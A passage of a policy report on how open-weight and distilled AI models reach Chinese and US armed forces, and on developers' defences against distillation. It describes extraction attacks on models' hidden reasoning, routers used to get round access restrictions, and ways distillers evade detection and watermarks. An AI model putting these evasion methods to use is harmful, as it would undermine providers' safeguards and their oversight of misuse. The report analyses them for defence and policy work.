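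Cheung told Reuters that the papers were the first substantial evidence of PLA experts "systematically researching" open models, especially Meta's, for military purposes. This is compatible with Pineau's view, since researchers can be serious about a technology and still produce a poor model. "Systematically" slightly overstates the evidence, since Reuters had three papers, one of them about policing.

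An experiment like ChatBIT is also cheap. LMSYS fine-tuned Vicuna in one day on eight accelerators for about $300. ChatBIT used the same base model and perhaps 50% more training examples, so its fine-tuning may well have cost less than a few thousand dollars. Most countries' armed forces, including those of Russia, Iran and Ukraine, could afford that, but this is not evidence that any of them has done it. Because a research institute can pay for such a project without senior approval, the project also reveals little about military priorities.

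### Other Chinese projects that used Llama

Chinese defence companies, military institutes and police researchers have described several other uses of Llama. The table draws on Cheung's article and *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future.

| Developer | Meta model | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) | Llama 2 | Jamming enemy radar in air combat | Simulation |
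| An institute of NORINCO, a state arms manufacturer | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | Directing simulated forces in training exercises | Research |
| Police in Yueqing, Zhejiang province | Llama | Summarising reports and ranking incidents | Under study |
| National University of Defense Technology | Llama 2 and Code Llama, 7 billion weights each | Processing satellite images | Patent application, October 2024 |
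| Academy of Military Sciences | Llama, alongside other models | Writing Chinese news briefs from English websites | Patent application, December 2024 |
| DataExa, a defence contractor | Llama, alongside other models | Command, intelligence analysis and strategy simulation | Company product |

AVIC's project has the most concrete result. Llama 2 set the general parameters for disrupting a radar, and smaller programs trained by reinforcement learning made quick adjustments as the enemy manoeuvred. The combination raised reward scores by about 25 to 31 per cent in a simulation. Designers assign these scores to outcomes they want, so the increase doesn't measure how many more aircraft would survive. The result also depends on how well the simulation represents enemy radar.

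NORINCO researchers explored using the model to control computer-generated forces, the simulated units that soldiers face in an exercise. These units normally follow fixed scripts. A language model could vary their behaviour and let them react to terrain and enemy movements, which might make training more realistic. Mistakes matter less in an exercise than in a real command system, so this is a fairly plausible early use for an imperfect model.

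It is less clear how far the policing work has progressed. Pomfret and Pang describe a June 2024 paper in which Llama had been used to process large amounts of police data, but Cheung says the techniques are still being studied, for instance in Yueqing. A heading in Cheung's article calls Llama-based models "deployed" for predictive policing and electronic warfare, but the text below it describes only studies and a simulation.

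Patent applications are even harder to interpret, because applicants often list every model that might work. In September 2024 another institute of the Academy of Military Sciences filed an application on summarising intelligence. It mentions Llama but also Gopher, a Google DeepMind model that outsiders could neither download nor buy. The satellite application from the National University of Defense Technology is better evidence, because it repeatedly refers to two specific Meta models.

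The first named inventor on the December application is Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper and evidently kept working on the problem afterward. Like the paper, the application proposes fine-tuning a general model for open-source intelligence. This time the listed candidates included Llama, BLOOM, from the international BigScience project, and three Chinese model families.

### Meta's ban on military use

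Meta's terms forbade using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", for developing weapons, and for other activities covered by US defence export controls. Services with more than 700 million users needed a separate licence. Pomfret and Pang point out that Meta had few ways to enforce these rules because its models were public.

The researchers ran LLaMA on their own machines, so Meta could not cut them off by closing an account. Outsiders learned of ChatBIT only because its developers published a paper. Cheung calls licence terms like Meta's "paper tigers". Meta could in principle sue for breach, but a PLA institute in Beijing has little reason to fear an American court.

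The ban did constrain companies with contracts and reputations to protect, including American defence contractors. Meta made an exception for them in November 2024, the same month as the reports on ChatBIT. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that Llama was available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to the private companies supporting them. He named 14 partners. Arranging this with so many partners probably took more than a few days, so the announcement was unlikely to be only a response to the reports.

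Some of the partners' projects were routine. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. Scale AI was fine-tuning it to help national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. ChatBIT's developers hoped their model would eventually do similar work. After November 2024, whether Meta permitted military use of Llama depended largely on who was using it.

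Clegg argued that China and other competitors were racing to develop open models, and that the United States would benefit if the world built on American ones. This is an argument for continuing to publish weights, but the researchers Meta had just called unauthorised could also obtain each new version it published, a drawback Clegg didn't discuss.

### American forces and OpenAI's open models

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, published in August 2025, gave American forces another option. By November, the US military and its contractors had shown significant interest in the models, according to CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), which summarizes a WIRED article. Like Chinese military researchers, they wanted secure models that they could run offline and adapt.

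The most detailed example is *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), which describes a version of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, 16 times as many as ChatBIT had. Its developers wrote four sets of test questions, on ground combat, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. They report that the model matched or beat GPT-5 on all four, except on battlefield medicine when the models reasoned at length and on general military knowledge when they reasoned only briefly.

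Matching GPT-5 would be impressive for a model whose weights would take up about 10 GB at four bits each, small enough for a good laptop. The result fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning works best on narrow tasks. But the developers wrote both the tests and the training set, and if they drew on the same manuals for both, fine-tuning prepared the model for these particular tests, an advantage GPT-5 did not have. The tests cover military knowledge and provide little evidence of how well the model handles long tasks with tools. The developers also checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the model's general abilities, and found a significant decline only in school arithmetic with brief reasoning.

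A PLA institute could repeat the EdgeRunner project with the same base model and its own manuals.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American forces could use the best closed models only under conditions. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts of $200 million each. By early 2026 Anthropic's Claude was still the only model from these companies on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human involvement. A Pentagon strategy memo of 9 January 2026 took the opposite position. The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) reports that the department insisted on using commercial AI regardless of the makers' policies, as long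 as it obeyed US law.

America's use of Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly set off the confrontation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research, worried that troops would get used to a model and then be "prevented from using it" in an emergency. Holding open weights would remove that danger.

The Pentagon turned first to another closed model. Within hours of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announcing that Anthropic would be labelled a supply-chain risk, OpenAI agreed to put ChatGPT on classified networks, according to Semafor's *Hours after Pentagon bans Anthropic, OpenAI strikes defense deal*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label took effect in March and barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

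The next round of agreements, on 1 May, introduced open models. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* lists seven suppliers for the secret and top-secret networks, including NVIDIA and the start-up Reflection AI. The contracts with these two were new and signalled an intention to offer open models too, according to To Vima's *ΗΠΑ* (2026). NVIDIA publishes the Nemotron family of open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said open models often suit national security better because users can understand and adapt them. Reflection had not yet released any model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, so the Pentagon could not test one before signing.

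Palantir, whose software had brought Claude into the classified networks, followed in June with a system based on Nemotron. According to *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026), the system lets US agencies run and control open models in their own secure environments.

But most of the replacements were closed models. Fortune (2026) reported that by September, service members could use special versions of ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified information. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early use of frontier models tuned for the military. Anthropic challenged its exclusion in court, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the ban, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

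The dispute probably helped the companies that offer open models, but it doesn't explain the Pentagon's interest in them, which began earlier. The Llama projects date from 2024 and the interest in gpt-oss from 2025. The Pentagon also wanted several suppliers so that it would not depend on one, but it can achieve that with closed models too. Republic World reports that Pentagon staff were reluctant to give up Claude because they considered it better than the alternatives. As long as rival frontier developers accept its terms, the Pentagon can escape one company's limits without accepting a weaker model, unlike an armed force that all of them exclude.

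### From Llama to Chinese models

The PLA now has strong open models from its own country. The Diplomat noted that DeepSeek had announced a strong reasoning model within weeks of the ChatBIT story. Chinese military developers were already mixing American and Chinese models in 2023 and 2024, so The Diplomat's view of Llama's use as a sign that China saw itself as far behind is too simple for those years. DataExa named Llama among the models behind its military system in October 2023, but a video from the following month indicates that the system's intelligence chatbot ran on the Chinese model ChatGLM. A NORINCO academy also chose ChatGLM for an intelligence model in October 2024, two months after researchers elsewhere in NORINCO had presented their work with Llama 2.

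Newer PLA work appears to have moved largely to Chinese models, which don't share Llama's limited grasp of Chinese, a drawback that Chinese researchers had found. The latest dated PLA document in Haver's study that mentions Llama is the December 2024 patent application from Geng's team. DeepSeek appears in procurement records from February 2025 onwards, more often than other Chinese models. However, Haver did not publish a comparable count for Llama, and procurement records cover only what the PLA buys, while researchers can download a model without buying anything.

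Recent papers do not always make clear whether the base model was American. Li, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *一种面向特定信息领域的大模型命名实体识别方法*, adapted a model to identify people, organisations and places in open-source information. Two of the three worked for the Political and Legal Affairs Commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Their abstract describes the base only as a small general-purpose model, which could be either a Llama or a Qwen.

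## How commercial Chinese models reach the Chinese armed forces

A PLA unit that adopts a Chinese open-weight model may benefit from American models without dealing with any American company. The Chinese developer may have collected American models' outputs and trained on them before publishing its weights. In that case, the unit only has to download the weights, because the developer has already gotten around the American restrictions.

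SCSP described this combined path in October 2026. A Chinese developer sends questions to a transfer station, an intermediary that resells access to American models and hides where requests come from. The station forwards them to the American company's API and returns the answers, which the developer uses to train a student model. Once the developer publishes the student's weights, anyone can reuse them, including state bodies. SCSP cautions that its diagram of the path is "not a traced chain for every model", and that using a transfer station doesn't prove a customer is distilling.

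CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has absorbed skills from an American model, other Chinese companies can freely distil that company's model. A PLA institute might therefore use a model that gained part of its skill indirectly from Claude or GPT, even though the model's developer never queried either. This makes the American contribution to any particular Chinese model even harder to trace.

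### What Chinese military users have bought, built and tested

Chinese military users have bought, tested and written about commercial Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, but the public evidence seldom shows whether a finished system is in service. Much of that evidence comes from Reuters, which reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records for a report that The Jerusalem Post carried in October 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study from the same month, analyses tenders. Newer records come from two US House committees, whose findings IANS reported in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

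| Date | Military user or developer | Model | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | PLA | Zhipu's GLM | Work on a military office network | Purchase notice |
| February 2025 | Norinco | DeepSeek | P60 combat-support vehicle | Product shown by its maker |
| May 2025 | Xi'an Technological University | DeepSeek | Assessing battlefield scenarios | Research |
| May 2025 | Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute | DeepSeek | Aircraft research | In use, according to a senior engineer |
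| 2025 | Beihang University | DeepSeek | Drone swarms that counter small aircraft | Patent filing |
| January 2026 | PLA | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command information system | Purchase notice |
| May 2026 | PLA | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building agents | Request for comments |
| June 2026 (reported) | PLA Unit 61716 and a Chinese firm | DeepSeek | Not stated | Joint project, no reported service |
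| 2 July 2026 | PLA | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions | Purchase notice |
| 10 July 2026 | PLA | DeepSeek | Cyber training facility | Purchase notice |

The P60 has had the most publicity. Norinco, the state arms manufacturer, unveiled it in February 2025 as a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters describes it as "powered by DeepSeek" but doesn't explain what the model does. DeepSeek had released R1 only weeks earlier, so Norinco can hardly have designed the vehicle around it. R1 would also need about 336 GB of memory at four bits per weight, which is a lot for a vehicle's computer. Perhaps a much smaller DeepSeek model interprets orders or plans routes while other software drives. Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products it found had been built, and it reports no PLA order for the P60.

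Communist Party officials promoted the vehicle in press statements. But according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the party had earlier tried to censor reports that the PLA had used Ernie, a commercial model from the Chinese company Baidu. DeepSeek's prominence in public sources may therefore partly reflect what officials wanted people to see.

Unit 61716 is an operational unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan. CNAS says the unit has worked with a Chinese firm on an AI system that uses DeepSeek. This is good evidence of military interest and some evidence of a real project, but CNAS doesn't say that the unit has put the system into service. If the system writes propaganda, which would be a natural use, it mainly needs fluent Chinese and knowledge of Taiwan. DeepSeek would presumably have most of that without drawing on an American model.

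The Xi'an researchers said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they thought would take a conventional planning team 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this. The system would have had about five milliseconds per scenario, less time than a large language model normally needs to write one token. Either many copies ran at once or, more likely, an ordinary simulation program did most of the assessing. The comparison with human planners is also strange, because it gives them only 17 seconds per scenario.

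Procurement records are better evidence than claims of this kind because they show that a buyer intended to spend money. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. Cheung and Lau found dozens of documents over six months that explicitly asked for DeepSeek-based tools. The PLA's procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million over six months. Most of these presumably had nothing to do with AI, and the most secret purchases wouldn't appear there.

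Some of the tenders led to contracts, most of which went to private companies. One of the biggest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, may work on classified projects and mainly uses Huawei processors in its machines. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that close to three-quarters of 338 organisations supplying AI-related goods and services to the PLA reported no state ownership.

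The July 2026 notice for a cyber training facility is the most worrying of the newer records. According to IANS, the PLA wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" at the facility. The House committees didn't identify a live operation in which the PLA had used the model. A purchase notice doesn't necessarily mean a long-term commitment either. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a study by three CSET researchers, who found that many PLA requests had short timelines suited to quick, fairly cheap experiments.

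SCSP found documented use of DeepSeek and Qwen by the Chinese state, but only indirect state ties for Moonshot and MiniMax. The House committees have since cited the May 2026 request for comments, in which the PLA named Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models among four families that had to work without internet access. This is direct evidence of the PLA's interest, but a request for comments comes before a purchase. Anthropic also believes that one of Moonshot's customers was probably affiliated with the PLA, though nobody outside Anthropic can check this.

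### American accusations and Chinese replies

In October 2025 a State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The spokesperson gave no details, though the department may have intelligence about direct help from DeepSeek. The tenders don't prove that DeepSeek helped willingly, because the PLA can use published weights without the company's help or knowledge. Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States and has neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one. A PLA contractor could likewise run a published model on servers in Beijing without paying the developer or signing an agreement.

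As evidence of direct contact, the committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force, which is thought to handle cyber espionage and electronic warfare, had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The full report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published. They also had a political purpose. Their Republican chairmen want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work, and they announced the findings in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) under a headline about China getting American companies "addicted" to its models.

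John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen, had earlier accused Nvidia of helping DeepSeek. Infobae's *El régimen chino acelera la integración de DeepSeek en tareas militares* (2026) reports that he wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Nvidia specialists who had helped DeepSeek fit its algorithms and software to the company's chips. The PLA used the resulting models later, so the letter is evidence of American engineering help to a commercial developer, not of help to the PLA or of distillation.

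US security agencies assess that the Chinese government probably knew about the commercial distillation campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies did not conclude that the government ordered the distillation for its armed forces.

DeepSeek, Norinco and China's defence ministry didn't respond to Reuters' questions about military AI, and Alibaba didn't respond to questions about Qwen, so none of them has confirmed or denied the accounts of military use. Chinese replies have focused on distillation. Fudan University objects that the United States has turned the dispute into a diplomatic campaign, in which the State Department told its missions worldwide to raise the alleged theft and name DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

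### The evidence for each link in DeepSeek's case

DeepSeek is the best model for testing the path SCSP describes, because it has been accused in detail of distillation and there are many signs of military use. Outputs from American models strengthened the PLA through DeepSeek only if every link below holds.

| Link | Strength of the public evidence |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained on American models' outputs | Strong for some outputs, moderate for deliberate distillation before R1 |
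| Those outputs made its models noticeably better | Weak for V3 and R1, somewhat stronger for later models |
| The PLA could get the weights | Conclusive |
| The PLA adopted the models | Strong for purchases and trials, weak for routine use |
| The models are militarily useful | Moderate for office work, weak for combat |

#### Training on American outputs

DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3, R1's base model, included text from other companies' models, but denies training R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI. A House committee concluded in 2025 that deliberate distillation was "highly likely", according to *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, which Mahmood (2026) presented to Congress on behalf of the America First Policy Institute. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to get around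 its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Mahmood takes V3's tendency to call itself ChatGPT as a sign of very extensive distillation, but the model-written text in the web pages could also explain it.

The best-known military uses of DeepSeek's models came too early to have benefited from the exchanges in Anthropic's largest count for the company, which comes from July 2026. The P60, the Xi'an study and the tenders that Reuters reviewed all date from 2025, so they can involve only V3, R1 and DeepSeek's other models of that time. A system bought under the July 2026 notices might benefit if the contractor installs a later version.

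The timing fits better for Qwen. US agencies accuse Alibaba of distilling several Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The PLA then named Qwen in notices in January, May and July 2026. But there are fewer records of the military using Qwen, and the notices don't show which version the PLA wanted.

#### Improvement from those outputs

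Mahmood thinks DeepSeek's researchers probably began with a few accounts and a few thousand examples. Even a small number of examples can help, since 920 of R1's solutions greatly improved another student model. But this is limited evidence for the House committees' 2026 claim that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Mahmood acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

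He does offer an indirect argument. Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones, and he considers it highly unlikely that independent innovation would produce such a regular pattern, whereas copying naturally would. The pattern is less regular than he suggests. By SCSP's figures, the gap had nearly closed by January 2025 and then widened again. Distillation would help to explain a lag of a few months, but so would ordinary methods such as reading the leading companies' research and hiring people who understand it.

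#### Availability and adoption

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the models are available to the PLA. PLA buyers have asked for models that run entirely on internal networks.

There is also good evidence of military adoption, if trials count. The PLA has awarded contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, and a senior engineer at the Shenyang institute, who helped develop two of China's carrier-based fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek for research. Cheung and Lau nevertheless call adoption "nascent". Police forces are trying out the same models, mostly to draft documents and do other basic tasks.

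#### Military usefulness

Many Chinese military researchers are enthusiastic about DeepSeek. Some at the National University of Defense Technology think it could combine radar, satellite and drone data for electronic warfare, letting commanders change tactics and deploy countermeasures much faster. But researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles, and say V3 sometimes gives unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence institutes have also reported unpredictable delays, results they couldn't reproduce when the network was under strain, and tests too small to support firm conclusions.

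Some of the technical arguments in this literature are also poor. The Academy's researchers reportedly recommend V3 for field use because it is more compact than R1, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and both have the same number of weights. Another paper claims that DeepSeek's design cuts the energy used in training by about 40 per cent compared with models like GPT-4, and treats this saving as important for running the model at the front. A drone only runs the finished model, so the energy used in training does not matter there. The mistakes may come from Cheung and Lau's summary, but if they are in the papers themselves, some of the researchers promoting DeepSeek may have little experience of using it.

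The whole chain matters only if a military task also depends on the skills DeepSeek took from American models. According to Help Net Security, the US agencies list these skills as reasoning, writing, answering questions, tool use and specialised tasks such as legal work. Tool use would help a model write software or practise cyberattacks, but it would help much less with checking a hospital's records in Chinese, which is the sort of work the PLA could most easily use a model for.

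### Whether the PLA would have had the same model anyway

The PLA might have obtained almost the same model even if DeepSeek had never distilled an American one. Much of what attracts Chinese military researchers to DeepSeek came from the company's own engineering. They value its modest need for computing power, its ability to run on Huawei's chips and its Chinese origin, which fits Beijing's aim of "algorithmic sovereignty", or less dependence on Western technology. Training on Claude's answers can't give a model an efficient architecture, and it has no bearing on DeepSeek's Chinese origin.

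DeepSeek could also produce reasoning without worked examples. Its R1 paper describes R1-Zero, which the company trained from V3 by reinforcement learning alone and which came close to R1 in mathematics. This suggests that R1 did not depend on a few thousand copied examples, if DeepSeek used them. It doesn't prove complete independence, because American text in V3's pre-training data may have helped. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes China's AI companies as inventive and talented, and notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China.

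The PLA also has substitutes. Haver judged in 2025 that the PLA very likely used models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience as well as from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Tsinghua University. In its notice for medical software, the PLA accepted either DeepSeek or Qwen, so it would hardly notice if one of them were slightly weaker. Distillation might have improved all the Chinese models, in which case the PLA would benefit from American models whichever Chinese one it used. But even without distillation, the PLA could download American open-weight models such as gpt-oss.

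Timing strengthens the argument. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the American ones. If, for illustration, they would have been a year behind without distillation, the PLA would have received each new level of ability about five and a half months later. That delay would matter little for translation, record-keeping and much staff work, since putting a model into service can take longer than that.

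80,000 Hours argues that China couldn't keep up without American help, but it emphasises American chips. That also complicates the case against distillation, because the PLA might depend more on American hardware than on the outputs of American models. The Reuters review found 35 patent applications mentioning Nvidia's A100 chip from the National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with a history of defence research. Over the same two years, these institutions filed 15 AI patents that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips.

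The shortage of chips is also the best argument that distillation matters. CNAS points out that distillers generate their training data on American infrastructure, which frees their own scarce computing power for other work. Companies with few chips would therefore gain the most, and they would gain more as their distillation campaigns grew. A few thousand examples before R1 may have made little difference, but tens of millions of exchanges in 2026, many of them aimed at programming and long tasks with tools, could make a much larger one. Nobody outside the companies has measured the effect.

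The counter-argument is therefore most convincing for the military projects of 2025 and for routine work, and least convincing for a cyber facility like the one in the July 2026 notice. A later DeepSeek model could use the skills distillers have sought most there, and a few months can matter in cyber work. Neither IANS nor the House committees it cites have said which version of DeepSeek the PLA wanted for the facility, or whether it has been built.

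## What developers and governments do to close the two routes

Developers have made the hidden reasoning of their closed models much harder to extract, at least by their own measurements. Ordinary answers are harder to protect, because paying customers need them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor a government can get the copies back. Governments have aimed most of their measures at commercial distillers, so these measures would affect a military institute only indirectly.

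### Protecting hidden reasoning

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI encrypts its closed models' reasoning before sending it to the customer's software, so customers can't read it. The software returns the encrypted block with its next request, which lets the model build on its earlier work without OpenAI having to store it. In July 2026 people tried to have such blocks read outside the conversations they came from. OpenAI said nobody had broken the encryption, and it closed the gap. Independent researchers had meanwhile found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could no longer carry out the same attacks after reporting them to the companies.

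OpenAI now ties each block of reasoning to its conversation. If a customer changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it, according to IT之家. Older models with weaker protections can't read the new models' blocks. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning and runs classifiers on questions and answers to catch requests that the models fail to refuse.

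OpenAI tested these defences on GPT-6.2 Astra and published the results in November 2026. It used six attacker models to try to extract hidden reasoning, and these models adapted their attacks to the responses. OpenAI compared the results with those for GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards.

| Reasoning the attackers wanted | Success against GPT-6 Astra | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra | Attempts needed for 10,000 traces |
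|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 18,500 before, 5 million after |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 43,700 before, 1.1 million after |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that every success yields one usable trace and that the rates hold over millions of attempts, which the published results don't establish. An attacker would also choose the easier target, which used to be earlier reasoning, at 54 per cent, and is now current reasoning, at 0.9 per cent. The attacker's best rate therefore fell about 60-fold rather than 270-fold. A thousand traces, roughly the number that greatly improved one of R1's students, would still take about 110,000 attempts, and each would give OpenAI a chance to notice the account.

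The test has other limits. OpenAI designed it and chose the attackers, which were all automated. A skilled team with months to work might find a type of attack that none of the six models tried, much as outside researchers found weaknesses in three companies' services that summer. The comparison also changes the model and the safeguards together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A low extraction rate also doesn't measure how much worse a distilled student model becomes. In OpenAI's study of student models, most of the advantage of exact traces disappeared after reinforcement learning.

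The results also cover only OpenAI's own safeguards. In September, OpenAI had yet to bring the versions of its models hosted by partners up to the same standard, according to Tom's Hardware. Distillers have switched providers before to find weaker protections, and they could switch between hosts of the same model just as easily.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimated that distillers were harvesting 90 to 99 per cent less data than before. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens.

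Anthropic's figure comes from real traffic, which is an advantage over a laboratory test. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so a campaign it misses entirely would make the figure look better. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that no outsider has audited the result and that distillers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system.

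### What the protection costs honest users

Customers who see only a summary of a model's reasoning find it harder to work out why an answer is wrong. A programmer, for example, may not be able to tell whether the model misread the request or made a mistake ten steps later. Outside researchers also find it harder to check whether the model's reasoning is honest.

The newer restrictions also interfere with ordinary software, because some programs shorten or edit a long conversation before sending it back to the model, or switch it from an expensive model to a cheaper one. With two of Anthropic's recent models, API accounts opened since 31 August cannot change some earlier parts of a conversation. KultureGeek reports that some customers have had to adapt their software.

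Filters also block some honest requests. Anthropic says its system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases, but the share of blocked requests that are honest also depends on how rare extraction attempts are. In an invented example, 1,000 of every million requests are attempts to extract reasoning, and the filter catches 950 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it also blocks 999 of the 999,000 honest requests, so just over half of the blocked requests come from honest customers. The actual error rate may be well below 0.1 per cent, which would make that share smaller.

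Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some of the requests its filters block. This makes repeated probing expensive, but innocent customers can also be charged for blocked requests. Anthropic gives up some revenue too. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from suspicious networks.

### Finding the accounts

Hiding a model's reasoning does not protect its answers, so providers also look for people collecting those answers. CNAS groups the available evidence into four kinds: what the customer asks, who the customer appears to be, where the requests come from, and how the customer behaves over time. OpenAI looks for users who have its models grade answers, try to extract reasoning or produce large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. These activities closely match the ways distillers use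 a teacher model.

Distillation is hard to detect because a single request usually looks harmless. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which thousands of honest customers might write. Such prompts become suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts that share features such as a payment method.

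Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. These counts are a poor measure of success because resellers replace the accounts they lose. CNAS describes one Chinese reseller that lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses. Quick bans can still help by raising that cost. If an account that used to last a week now lasts two hours, the reseller needs 84 times as many to provide the same service.

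### Altered answers and watermarks

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to subtly alter the answers their models give to customers suspected of distillation, so that the answers become less useful for training. Unlike closing the account, this keeps the distiller paying for poor material instead of opening a new account.

Giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers works only if they don't notice. The agencies say the Chinese companies already have systems for detecting such countermeasures. A distiller who collects computer programs can run them and discard those that fail, but an altered intelligence summary or essay is much harder to spot because no program can check it. The method could therefore be more effective against some military projects than against commercial ones, provided the provider has identified the military customer. It is also the worst defence for a wrongly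 suspected customer, who could complain about being blocked but may rely on a subtly worse answer.

Watermarks serve to identify a student after training. One common design uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the first half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count. If a text has n tokens and g of them come from the favoured half, the test is

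z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

A student trained on enough watermarked text can pick up some of the bias. If 5,200 of the 10,000 tokens in a student's answers come from the favoured half, where chance would give about 5,000, the z-score is 200/50 = 4. Chance alone would produce a score that high about once in 30,000 tests. If the student's bias is half as strong, the test needs four times as much text to reach the same certainty.

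Further training or rewording of the collected answers can weaken the trace, and PLA-affiliated researchers have studied how to distil a model without keeping its watermark. A student that learned only from the teacher's grades may never pick up the bias, since it copied none of the teacher's wording. The test also requires samples of the student's writing, and OpenAI can't query a model that runs inside a closed military network. Watermarks are much more useful against a commercial developer that publishes its model or sells access to it.

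### Sharing warnings between companies

A collector who splits 12,000 requests evenly among four providers may look to each of them like a customer making 3,000. Combining the providers' information would reveal the whole campaign, but CNAS finds that every party has some reason not to share.

| Party | What it can see | Why the warning may go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | All traffic on its own service | Uncertainty about competition and privacy law |
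| Cloud company hosting the model | All traffic to the models it hosts | Promises to keep customers' data from developers |
| Routing service that passes requests to many models | The customer behind a request | No duty to tell the developer |
| Reseller of unauthorised access | Sometimes the customer and the questions | Its business depends on concealment |

Cloud companies complicate efforts to stop distillation. Amazon promises customers that it won't share their questions and answers with model developers, which matters to businesses with confidential data. Cloud companies also have less to lose from distillation than developers do, because they sell access to many models, including open-weight ones from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

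Competition law could make rival companies hesitate to share information about customers, and the Stored Communications Act limits what a provider may disclose about them. CNAS wants the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission to declare that companies may share technical warning signs, as the two agencies did for cyber threats in 2014. It also suggests that companies exchange hashes, which are short codes computed from prompts, so that two providers can recognise matching text without showing it to each other. Changing one word of a prompt completely changes an ordinary hash, so the companies would need a kind that gives similar prompts similar codes.

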